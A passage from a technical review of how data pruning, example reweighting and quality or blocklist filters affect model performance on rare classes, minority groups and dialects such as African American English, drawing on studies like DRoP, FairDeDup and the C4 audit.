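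Small differences in these figures mean little. The researchers set aside half of the test images for other uses, which leaves about 50 per class in CIFAR-100, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by about two percentage points. They averaged three runs, but the lowest accuracy among 100 classes still depends partly on chance.

The classes in these collections are also the same size, so the weakest class is the hardest to recognise rather than the rarest. In a further test, Vysogorets and colleagues made TinyImageNet unbalanced, with the largest class up to 20 times the size of the smallest. Their method again beat EL2N, both on average and on the weakest classes.

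### Why keeping more of a hard class may not help it

Vysogorets and colleagues explain the problem with a model small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that each image is a single number x. Images from an easy class follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, and images from a hard class follow one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A classifier chooses a threshold t and assigns everything above it to the hard class. The error rates are

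R_easy(t) = Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5)

R_hard(t) = Φ(t − 1)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

With equal numbers from each class, the threshold with the fewest errors is about −0.17. The easy class then has an error rate of 4.8% and the hard class 12.1%, for an average of 8.5%. The fairest threshold is −1/3, where both classes have an error rate of 9.1% and average accuracy is 0.6 points lower.

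A classifier trained to minimise its average error will choose the fairer threshold if the class proportions are right. The best threshold is where the two bell curves cross, after scaling each curve by its class's share of the data. At −1/3, the threshold is 1.33 standard deviations from both means, but the easy class's curve is twice as tall there because it is half as wide. The curves therefore cross at −1/3 if the easy class has half as many examples as the hard class. In general, the condition is

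n_easy / n_hard = σ_easy / σ_hard

where n is the number of examples and σ the standard deviation. To prune 400 examples, 200 from each class, down to 200, a developer would keep about 67 easy ones and 133 hard ones, drawn at random within each class.

The random draw is essential. Vysogorets and colleagues contrast it with deleting the most typical examples, those closest to their class's mean, a method they adapted from *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022). Halving the data this way means deleting every example within about 0.46 of its class's mean. That leaves 36% of the easy class and 64% of the hard class, close to the ideal third and two thirds.

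Yet the best threshold stays at −0.17. All the deleted examples lie between −1.46 and −0.54 or between 0.54 and 1.46, so any threshold between −0.54 and 0.54 makes the same mistakes as before. Random deletion in the same proportions also removes some of the easy examples near the boundary. The best threshold then moves to about −0.31, and the error rates become 8.3% and 9.5%. So with the same class proportions, the worst-class error can be 12.1% or 9.5%, depending on which examples the developer deletes within each class.

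The result won't carry over exactly to neural networks, which don't learn by counting mistakes along a line. Vysogorets and colleagues tested the idea on real images by keeping the class proportions that GraNd and Forgetting had produced but choosing the images within each class at random. These subsets often gave better worst-class accuracy than the subsets chosen using the original scores.

The DRoP method sets the proportions deliberately. The developer trains a preliminary model, measures its error rate on each class with held-out images, and keeps a random fraction of each class:

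class retention rate = overall retention rate × (class error / average error)

Suppose two equally large classes have error rates of 10% and 50%, and the developer wants to keep 30% of the data. The average error is 30%, so the developer keeps 10% of the images in the easy class and 50% of those in the hard class. If the formula gives more than 100% for a class, the developer keeps the whole class and shares the surplus among the others.

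Training on half of CIFAR-100, chosen with DRoP, raised worst-class accuracy by 9.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points compared with training on the full dataset. Most of the fall in the average came from having less data, since training on a random half lowered it by 5.2 points. Training on all the images, with each class weighted by its error rate, raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points. With 80% of TinyImageNet, however, DRoP's worst-class accuracy was slightly lower than random selection's, at 16.9% against 17.3%.

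### Light and heavy pruning

Other studies of hard classes report much milder effects, mostly because they pruned less. Sorscher and colleagues trained networks on 80% of ImageNet, choosing the images by one of three scores: EL2N, Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score, or a typicality score that Sorscher's team developed. They compared each network's accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes with that of a network trained on the full dataset. Accuracy hardly changed on most classes and fell very slightly on the hardest ones.

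A safeguard probably contributed to this result. Sorscher and colleagues found that pruning by any score they tested made class sizes more unequal, whether they deleted the easy images or the hard ones. Some classes consisted almost entirely of low-scoring images and others of high-scoring ones, so any cut-off removed images mostly from particular classes. In their main ImageNet experiments, they therefore guaranteed each class at least half of the images it would have kept under equal pruning. When 80% of the images are kept, no class can lose more than 60% of its own. Average accuracy was lower without this minimum.

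*Classification Bias on a Data Diet* (Pote, Adnan and others, 2023), an earlier study of EL2N that Vysogorets and colleagues also cite, found that models were more accurate on weak classes when 80–90% of the images were kept than when all of them were. The GraNd result at 80% in the table above fits this finding.

The reversal with heavier pruning makes sense because large collections contain many near-repeats of easy images. When a developer uses a difficulty score to delete a tenth or a fifth of the data, most of the deleted images can be near-repeats, which leaves the hard classes almost intact and increases their share. When the developer deletes 70% or 90%, there are too few easy images to remove, so the pruning also cuts into the hard classes and keeps their strangest images.

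Sorscher and colleagues provide some theory for this by analysing a simple linear classifier that learns from examples labelled by another linear classifier. Keeping the hardest examples beat random selection when examples were plentiful relative to the number of parameters. It did worse than random when examples were scarce, and keeping the easiest was then better. They explain that easy examples convey the rough outline of a task and hard ones the detail, which is of little use without the outline. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same switch. A rare group resembles a small dataset inside a large one, so the pruning rule that suits the majority may be wrong for the group, although Sorscher and colleagues didn't test this.

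In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) pruned ImageNet much further. With half the images, average accuracy was 64.1% for EL2N and 67.2% for random selection. With a tenth of the images, it was 11.2% for EL2N and 48.6% for random selection. In Sorscher and colleagues' experiments, EL2N did slightly better than random selection down to 60% of the data, but those experiments used the class floor and a more lenient measure of accuracy.

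### Birds on the wrong background

CIFAR-100 and ImageNet show what happens to hard classes, but Waterbirds is a better test for rare groups. It contains pictures of landbirds and waterbirds, with most waterbirds shown on water and most landbirds in forest. A model can do well on average by relying on the background, but it then fails on the few landbirds shown on water and waterbirds shown in forest. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

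Zhang and colleagues tested ten existing pruning methods, including random selection, and a new one based on visual concepts. The new method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a short list of active features drawn from a set of 16,384. Many of these features correspond to recognisable things such as a branch, a hand or a patch of sky. The method then describes each image by the concepts in it and how strongly each one appears.

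The method then builds the subset one image at a time. For each concept, it adds up how strongly the concept appears in the images chosen so far, and the concept's score is the natural logarithm of one plus that total. Adding an image with one unit of a concept raises the score by 0.69 if the concept is absent from the subset, but by only 0.01 if the total is already 99. Common concepts soon add little to the score, so the method starts to favour images with uncommon ones. Other methods also reward a subset for its coverage instead of scoring each image alone.

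A second term keeps the method from selecting outliers. It raises an image's score for the concepts in other images that have it among their three nearest neighbours. An image that resembles no others gets no such increase, so the method favours uncommon images that are similar to some others.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, on Waterbirds and on Spawrious, a similar test with dog breeds and backgrounds. Training on all the data gives 80.1% on Waterbirds and 76.3% on Spawrious.

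| Method | Waterbirds, 10% kept | 30% | 50% | Spawrious, 10% kept | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.3 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 72.6 | 68.8 |
| Forgetting | 31.6 | 60.1 | 73.4 | 61.1 | 67.9 | 74.3 |
| EL2N | 31.0 | 64.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 61.0 |
| Concept-based | 68.6 | 77.9 | 79.3 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 72.3 |

Waterbirds shows the same dependence on pruning depth. Both difficulty scores do about 21 points worse than random selection when a tenth of the data is kept, and about four points better when half is kept. The concept-based method does 16 points better than random selection when a tenth is kept. Its result doesn't seem to depend on tuning, since it stayed between 65.4% and 69.8% for all seven weights that Zhang and colleagues tried for the neighbour term.

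Spawrious is an exception. EL2N beats random selection by 10.8 points with a tenth of the data and loses by 7.8 points with half of it, the opposite of the pattern on Waterbirds. Forgetting does worse than random selection at 10% and 30% and better at 50%. Some of this variation must be noise, because random selection itself does worse with half of the data than with 30%. But an 11-point lead is hard to dismiss, so we can't assume that difficulty scores always harm the worst group under heavy pruning. If the hardest images in a collection are mostly the ones that break the usual pattern, a difficulty score could select the images the model needs. Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether this was true of Spawrious.

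For Waterbirds they did count the pattern-breaking images in each subset, and they ran controls that separate how many such images a method keeps from which ones. All the subsets contain 10% of the data:

| Subset | Share of pattern-breaking images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% |
| Forgetting | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Concept-based | 18.8% | 68.6% |
| Random within fixed group sizes | 18.8% | 63.7% |
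| Easiest within fixed group sizes | 18.8% | 64.0% |
| Hardest within fixed group sizes | 18.8% | 52.2% |

Forgetting kept a slightly larger share of the rare images than random selection did, yet the model did 20.7 points worse. The last three rows suggest why. With group sizes held equal, a model trained on the hardest images scores 11.5 points lower than one trained on randomly chosen images. This result, from another team and on a collection with real minority groups, strongly supports the argument in DRoP. Group sizes also explain most of the concept-based method's 16.3-point lead over ordinary random selection. Including more pattern-breaking images accounts for 11.4 points, and which images it picked accounts for the other 4.9.

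Choosing images purely for rarity also failed. Zhang and colleagues tested this on NABirds, a dataset for identifying bird species, by ranking images only by how uncommon their concepts were. With a tenth of the data, accuracy was 33.1%, compared with 35.6% for random selection and 42.9% for the full concept-based method. Many of the images chosen for rarity were isolated outliers.

NABirds also has an unusual case unrelated to the class label. Only 160 of its 23,929 training images activate a concept for a human hand. A random tenth of the training set kept 20 of them, each showing a different species, while the concept-based tenth kept 60, covering 50 species. On test pictures where a hand was prominent, accuracy was 28.6% with the random tenth and 51.4% with the concept-based tenth. Those percentages are consistent with 10 and 18 correct answers out of 35, so the test sample may be very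 small.

### Removing near-duplicates from web data

Developers of large image-text models often prune by removing near-duplicates, which seems harmless because a near-duplicate adds little. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues tested this on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. They used SemDeDup, which uses an existing model to convert each image into a list of numbers, treats images with very similar lists as duplicates and keeps one from each set. They removed half of the collection and trained CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with descriptions.

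Scores on standard tests barely changed. On ImageNet, the share of pictures with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell from 89.9% to 89.7%. Slyman and colleagues also compared how well the models recognised the occupations of people in different groups. The gap between people perceived as masculine and feminine grew from 10.4 to 11.3 points on average, and from 30.3 to 34.6 points for the occupation with the largest gap. Between people with lighter and darker skin, the average gap grew from 10.0 to 11.2 points, but the largest gap shrank from 35.4 to 34.2. Gaps between age groups shrank slightly.

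In a search test, gender imbalance increased on every measure. For race, the most favoured group had a smaller advantage, but the most disadvantaged group fell further behind.

These results are harder to interpret than those for Waterbirds, because the study had no randomly chosen half for comparison. Slyman and colleagues do provide some evidence about which images SemDeDup keeps. They ran it on a smaller set of labelled photographs, with ten different random starts, and the share showing people outside the majority gender category fell from 32.9% to 31.9%. SemDeDup therefore kept about 48.5% of the photographs of those people and 50.8% of those of everyone else. The difference was consistent but small, and it seems unlikely to explain a four-point increase in the largest gap.

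Their modified method, FairDeDup, uses a list of 110 descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. From each set of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the description with the weakest representation so far. The largest gender gap fell to 29.8 points, slightly below the full-data result, with no loss on ImageNet compared with SemDeDup. But the average gap between middle-aged and younger people grew from 6.3 to 7.5 points. The method also has to work within clusters of similar images, so if one cluster contains mostly male dancers and another mostly female ones, it can't trade images between them.

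Language filters are a blunter form of selection. *No Filter* (2024) found that the common practice of keeping only pictures with English captions made models worse at recognising images from poorer communities and other cultures, and that this loss didn't show up on popular benchmarks such as ImageNet. Filtering captions by language also changes which images remain, because people who write in different languages photograph different homes, food and streets.

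### What carries over to language models

We can't infer from these experiments how large the effects would be for text. An image classifier can't name a class it has never seen, but a language model can partly make up for missing dialect text with what it learned from the standard language. Most of the experiments also involved training small networks on the same images many times, unlike pretraining on trillions of tokens.

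DRoP's remedy is also hard to copy because it requires a label for every example and a reliable error rate for every group. Nobody has a complete list of the unusual requests people might make. In messier data, a high error rate may also come from wrong labels, and the formula would then give the largest quota to the worst-labelled group.

The warning about averages applies to prompts as well as images, and the Waterbirds controls also bear on studies of text. If a filter keeps a normal share of the examples in a dialect but picks the strangest ones, its retention rate will look normal even though the model may get worse on that dialect. So while a low retention rate is useful evidence of harm, a normal one is weaker evidence of safety.

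The effect of starting from a pretrained model is less clear. Sorscher and colleagues used a vision transformer, the same general type of network as a language model, pretrained on a large image collection. Fine-tuning it on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 worked as well as fine-tuning it on the full dataset. Small subsets also do well on average in instruction tuning. But CIFAR-10 has ten equally large classes and no rare groups. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet, and pruning still hurt performance on the worst groups.

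Zhang and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on the same Waterbirds subsets. With a tenth of the data, worst-group accuracy was 54.3% for random selection, 63.7% for the concept-based method, 30.4% for EL2N and 3.9% for Forgetting. Even with half of the data, the difficulty scores did worse than random selection on the transformer, although they had beaten it on the older type of network. Light or moderate pruning that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

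There is some direct evidence from small text classification tasks. Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, started with datasets that included extra examples written to counteract gender bias, then pruned both the original and the added examples with a score designed to favour fairness. On three datasets, models trained on no more than half of the examples treated the genders more equally than models trained on all of them. As with FairDeDup, someone had to decide in advance which groups the selection should protect.

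## Does changing an example's weight change what a large network learns?

A developer can give low-scoring examples less weight instead of deleting them. How much milder this is than pruning depends on how long the network trains. If training continues until the network fits every example, the weights may barely affect the final result. Developers usually stop training language models well before that point, so a low weight can have some of the same effect as deletion.

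### Importance weighting and effective sample size

Importance weighting uses two probabilities for each example x: q(x), the probability of drawing it from the available data, and p(x), its probability in the population of interest. The example's weight is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). For any quantity f, such as a model's loss,

E_q[w(x) f(x)] = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) = E_p[f(x)]

Because q cancels, the weighted average is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples. The estimate from a single sample can still be far off. Suppose 1% of 10,000 examples are in some dialect, and a developer wants them to count for half of the total. Each dialect example gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and every other example gets 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51. Half of the estimate then depends on 100 examples, and one odd example among them counts as much as 99 of the other examples.

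The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If the individual measurements are independent and equally noisy, their weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of n_eff measurements. Here n_eff is about 396, even though there are 10,000 examples. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes a common remedy, raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. Taking the square root of each weight increases the effective sample size to about 6,000, but it also reduces the dialect's share of the total weight from 50% to 9% and biases the estimate.

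Suppose a rare group has 1,000 examples, and weighting by a utility score leaves 100 of them at weight 1 and cuts the other 900 to 0.1. The weights add up to 190 and their squares to 109, so the effective sample size is 190²/109, or about 331.

| Weights on the 1,000 rare examples | Total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 at 1, 900 at 0.1 | 190 | 331 |
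| 100 at 1, 900 deleted | 100 | 100 |
| All at 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |

The total weight determines how much the group influences training relative to everyone else. The effective sample size measures how much independent evidence about the group is left. The group has the same influence in the last two rows, but only deletion destroys evidence. A developer who notices the problem later can restore the first row by multiplying the weights in the last row by ten.

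Weights can also correct for an earlier selection step, but only if some examples of the affected kind survived it. Kimura and Hino define an example's weight as the overall retention rate divided by the retention rate for examples of that kind. If a filter keeps 10% of the pool but only 2% of the examples in a dialect, each surviving dialect example gets a weight of 5. If the filter keeps none of them, the dialect's retention rate is zero and the weight is undefined.

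### Why the weights can stop mattering

Importance weighting gives the right average loss, but a network trained on that loss won't necessarily behave differently. A small model usually will. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data has to miss some of the points, and the weights determine which ones. A large network can often fit all of its training data, so there is no such trade-off.

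Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weighting one class more heavily changes what a network learns from 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs. They trained a network with 17 different weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data). Early in training, the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs depended strongly on the weights, but by the end there was no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness, but the weights seem to have mattered no more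 than the random start.

When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training data, the network labelled more images as the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't correct this. They also found that the loss weights kept some of their influence under L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, but not under dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. For a developer who relies on L2 regularisation, the effect of a weight therefore depends on the size of a penalty that seems unrelated to it.

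Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why the effect of weighting fades during training. An example with weight w contributes roughly w·e^(−m) to the loss, where the margin m is how far the example lies on the correct side of the network's decision boundary. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by making the parameters larger, which increases all the margins together. The exponential term then keeps shrinking while w stays fixed, so the weight has less and less influence on what the network learns.

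Suppose one example has a weight of 0.01 and a margin of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a margin of 1.5. At first the second contributes about 60 times as much to the loss. After both margins have grown twentyfold, to 20 and 30, the first contributes about 220 times as much as the second. Training eventually concentrates on the examples closest to the boundary, whatever their weights. The proof requires every weight to be greater than zero, since a deleted example contributes nothing however large the margins become.

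This convergence can be very slow. For a linear classifier, Xu and colleagues show that the bound on the distance from the final solution shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Halving the bound can therefore require increasing training from a thousand steps to a million. The weights affect how quickly the classifier approaches the final solution, so they can matter a great deal if training stops early.

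*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), a small replication, found the same pattern with images of cats and dogs. After roughly 230 epochs, networks labelled about the same share of images as dogs whatever weighting they were trained with, up to 128:1. L2 regularisation preserved some of the weighting's effect when the classes were the same size, but it didn't help weighting correct an imbalance between them.

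Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the period before the effect fades. They trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. With ordinary training, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With more weight on the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions at similar rates, with balanced progress by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction between rare classes is inversely proportional to the weight on those classes, so cutting the weight to a tenth makes learning take ten times as long. The model still learns the distinction if training lasts long enough.

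### Why more weight can fail where deleting majority data works

If weights lose their effect, raising the weight of a rare group may not help that group either. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by training networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Most blond people in the set are women, and blond men make up under 1% of it. They weighted the four combinations of hair colour and gender to contribute equally to the loss, then varied the size of the network.

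The smallest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Large networks fitted every training image, including all the blond men, but their worst-group accuracy on new images fell below 40% even as their average accuracy improved.

Sagawa and colleagues argue that large networks tend to learn the solution that requires the least memorising. Suppose a dataset has 2,700 majority examples, for which a shortcut such as gender gives the right answer, and 300 minority examples, for which it doesn't. A network that uses the shortcut has to memorise the 300 exceptions, while one that uses the real feature, hair colour, has to memorise any examples too unclear to classify that way. If those are 20% of the dataset, it has to memorise 600 examples, so the shortcut requires less memorising. Giving the minority examples more weight doesn't change either number, so on this argument the network would still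 tend to learn the shortcut.

Deleting majority examples does change what a large network learns. With 300 majority and 300 minority examples, a network that uses the shortcut must still memorise 300 examples, but one that uses the real feature now has to memorise only 120. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues randomly cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, about ten points higher than the small network trained on the full weighted data. The two networks had about the same average accuracy.

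The explanation depends on a shortcut that works for the majority and fails for the minority. In simulations, increasing model size no longer hurt performance on the worst group once the researchers removed the shortcut or made the groups equal in size. The explanation applies less clearly when a model handles a language badly because it has seen little of it, since the main problem then is a lack of information.

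In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared reweighting examples with deleting them on CelebA, Waterbirds and two text datasets. One text task was to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the other was to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. In the table, groups are combinations of a label and an attribute, such as blond men, and classes are the labels alone. Reweighting here means changing how often an example is drawn during training. The last column covers only models trained with little regularisation and no early stopping.

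| Method | Average worst-group accuracy, best settings | With little regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Reweight groups | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Cut groups to equal size | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Reweight classes | 76.2% | 69.7% |
| Cut classes to equal size | 69.6% | 61.1% |

With good settings, reweighting the groups works about as well as cutting them to equal size. Without regularisation it loses 12 points, leaving it barely better than ordinary training, while cutting the groups loses only 1.5 points. (Group distributionally robust optimisation, which keeps shifting weight to the groups with the highest loss, did slightly better than either with its best settings but also lost about 10 points.)

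In the last row, cutting classes to equal size without considering the groups within them did worse than ordinary training. On the toxic-comment task, its worst-group accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 61.3% for ordinary training and 67.5% for reweighting the classes. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the random cut can remove most or all of the worst group's few examples. Deletion therefore helps by removing majority examples while keeping rare ones, unlike pruning with a utility score that removes rare examples. Doing this requires knowing which examples are rare.

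Large weights can also cause harm if training goes on too long. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that worst-group accuracy collapsed during long fine-tuning on CelebA and the toxic comments, whether the minority class had a higher loss weight or training drew it more often. The suggested cause is overfitting to the smallest group, because training repeats its few examples or weights them heavily.

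### Why weights matter more in language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model for one to three epochs, far fewer than the 1,000 that Byrd and Lipton used. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, an early language model, on deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, while the usual practice was to train for three or four.

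*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained on long worked solutions predicted nearly every token of their training data correctly after 16 epochs, whether they had 200 examples or 3,200. A model that stops after one to three epochs hasn't reached that point, so example weights should still affect what it learns. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Polish language model for three epochs, with the loss on each instruction example multiplied by a quality weight between 0 and 1. If unusual examples received low quality weights, the model probably learned less from them than it would have at full weight.

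Even unlimited training wouldn't always remove the effect, because a prompt can have more than one good answer. Suppose 100 training examples share the same prompt, and 90 have a long answer and 10 a short one. The loss is lowest when the model gives the short answer a probability of 10%. If the short answers have a weight of 0.1, they count as one example against 90, and the best probability falls to 1.1%. More training brings the model closer to that figure. Xu and colleagues prove something similar for linear classifiers, where the weights permanently affect the solution on any data that the classifier can't separate. Training can still remove the effect if the model can tell users who want short answers from those who want long ones, for instance by their wording, because it can then learn a separate answer for each group.

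The way a developer applies the weights matters too. With a loss weight of 0.1, the model still trains on the example in every epoch. If the developer instead draws the example a tenth as often as average, the model may never train on it. Over three epochs' worth of random draws, each such example would appear 0.3 times on average, and about 74% of them would never appear, which has the same effect as deleting them.

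When a developer wants a group to count more, drawing its examples more often has an advantage over increasing their loss weights. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on translation from English into Romanian, which had 600,000 training sentences, and Czech, which had 56 million. One standard sampling rule raises Romanian from 1% of the draws to about 29%. To get the same average loss from weights, the developer has to multiply the loss on each Romanian sentence by about 27. A batch of 100 sentences then contains about one Romanian sentence with a very large weight, instead of 29 with ordinary weights. This makes the updates noisier, for the same reason that the effective sample size was small in the dialect example. Loss weighting was slower, though both methods eventually reached the same validation loss. Heavy oversampling also led to overfitting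 on Romanian in some runs, so the researchers tried oversampling heavily at first and then returning to natural proportions. On a set of eight languages, this raised scores for translation into the low-resource languages by 3.1 points on the standard BLEU scale and lowered them for the high-resource ones by 0.2.

The clearest recent evidence that loss weights affect language models comes from pretraining. *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens, an eighth of them mathematics and the rest general knowledge. Doubling the weight of the mathematics raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 27.7% to 38.6%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test also rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.3%, but weights several times larger eventually reduced it.

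They also developed a rule that sets the weights automatically during training. In runs with code added to the mixture, the rule's average advantage over equal weights grew from 5.9 points at 120 billion tokens to 7.8 points at 240 billion. These were mostly single runs, but the effect was large and grew with training, unlike the effect Byrd and Lipton saw, which faded.

The automatic rule could be a problem for rare groups. It makes each domain's weight inversely proportional to the square root of its loss, so a domain with four times the loss of another gets half the weight. That suited mathematics, which had a lower loss than general knowledge. If a developer applied the same rule to languages, the ones the model predicted worst would get the least weight. The researchers didn't test this, and they warn that their results aren't evidence of better fairness or safety.

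Weighting methods for fine-tuning differ in which examples they count more. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) reduces the weight of examples the model has already mastered, which should favour rare ones it hasn't. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) gives more weight to easy examples so that the model keeps its earlier abilities, which should work against rare ones. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) bases its weights on influence, so a rare group's weight would depend on its share of the target.

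Rare groups are not the main concern of this research. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* lists the benefits of reweighting as faster convergence, better final performance, robustness to noisy or poisoned data, and efficient use of computation. *XDoGE* (2025) does aim to help under-represented languages, but it changes how often training draws each language instead of weighting the loss. No result from 2025 or 2026 seems to show how a low loss weight affects a language model's behaviour towards speakers of a dialect, people with minority preferences or victims of a rare harm. Finding out would require training the same model three times, with a group's examples at full weight, at a low weight and deleted, then testing each version on that group.

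## Do data filters remove minority languages and dialects?

Some widely used filters have removed text in minority dialects of English at much higher rates than text in standard English. How much of a whole language's text is removed depends heavily on whether the developer fixes each language's share of the data before scoring the documents. Nearly all of this evidence comes from pretraining. Most of it was gathered by counting documents or comparing scores without training a model, so it is better evidence of what filters remove than of how the removal changes a model's behaviour.

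### A list of banned words

C4 is a public pretraining corpus built from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. One of its filters deleted every page containing any word on a list of obscene or offensive terms, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's autocompletions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The filter cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. Deleting the same number of pages at random would have removed about 8% of the pages in each dialect.

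A model based on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data classified the pages by dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. One reason is that a word filter treats every use of a word alike, even though the word's offensiveness depends on who uses it. For example, the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

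The blocklist also removed pages on unusual subjects. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% fell into clusters that were mainly sexual, while other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of these removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive.

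African American English made up 0.07% of the pages left after blocklist filtering. The retention rates imply that its share would have been about 0.11% without the blocklist. The blocklist therefore cut its share by roughly a third, but there was very little of this text to begin with. The comparison doesn't show how much earlier filtering contributed to that scarcity, because both versions of the corpus had already passed through a language detector and several other filters.

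### Whose writing scores as high quality

OpenAI filtered the web text for GPT-3 (2020) with a quality classifier that compared each page with a trusted collection. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the classifier from its published description, with Wikipedia, books and popular web articles as the trusted text. They used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. These newspapers cover many of the same subjects, and each school's postcode links its articles to census data on the surrounding area.

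Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each factor had a small effect after the researchers controlled for the others. For example, the average score rose by one percentage point when home values doubled, or when the share of adults with degrees rose by 17 points. But the effects add up. One school might be in a fully urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees, and another in a fully rural county, where 20% do. If the urban school also has four times as many students and local homes cost four times as much, the regression predicts that its articles will score about 12 points higher. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

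Subject and style affected the score much more. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. A student's short piece about her own life would therefore tend to score badly in any dialect.

The classifier's scores also had little to do with other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. For essays from an English-language exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades but varied greatly with the essay question. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and non-fiction.

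The classifier had learned to recognise the kinds of writing in its trusted collection, so it filtered out text by people who seldom write in those genres, even if it didn't penalise their grammar. The study didn't train a language model on the filtered text, so we can only infer that such a model would serve those people less well.

### Sixteen filters and one dialect

Developers now use a wider range of filters. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 of them on African American English, which the paper calls African American Language. These included a language detector, a toxicity classifier, several classifiers trained on trusted collections, and language models that rate a text's quality or educational value.

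One study tested 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered pool of web text. The tweet-based model used in the C4 study assigned half of the documents to African American English and half to White-aligned English, in each case with at least 80% confidence. Thirteen of the filters, including the language detector and the toxicity classifier, gave the African American English documents lower scores on average.

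Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their trusted text. This is surprising, since Wikipedia contains little informal writing in any dialect. One reason may be that many of the documents are about musicians, whom Wikipedia covers at length.

A lower average score isn't enough to work out how many documents a filter would delete, because that also depends on the cut-off, but the researchers' counts for whole corpora give some idea. About 0.03% of the documents in a sample of FineWeb, a large web corpus, were in African American English, compared with only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational. A random subset would have kept the share at about 0.03%, so these documents seem to have passed the educational filter at roughly one-thirtieth of the average rate, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same web pages.

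All of these figures depend on a model to identify the dialect, and that is their weak point. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics to read texts from C4 that the model had flagged. The readers found features of African American English in 31% of the texts flagged with 80–90% confidence, and in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names. If the RedPajama-v2 documents were similar, the filters were right to give some of them low scores because they were junk.

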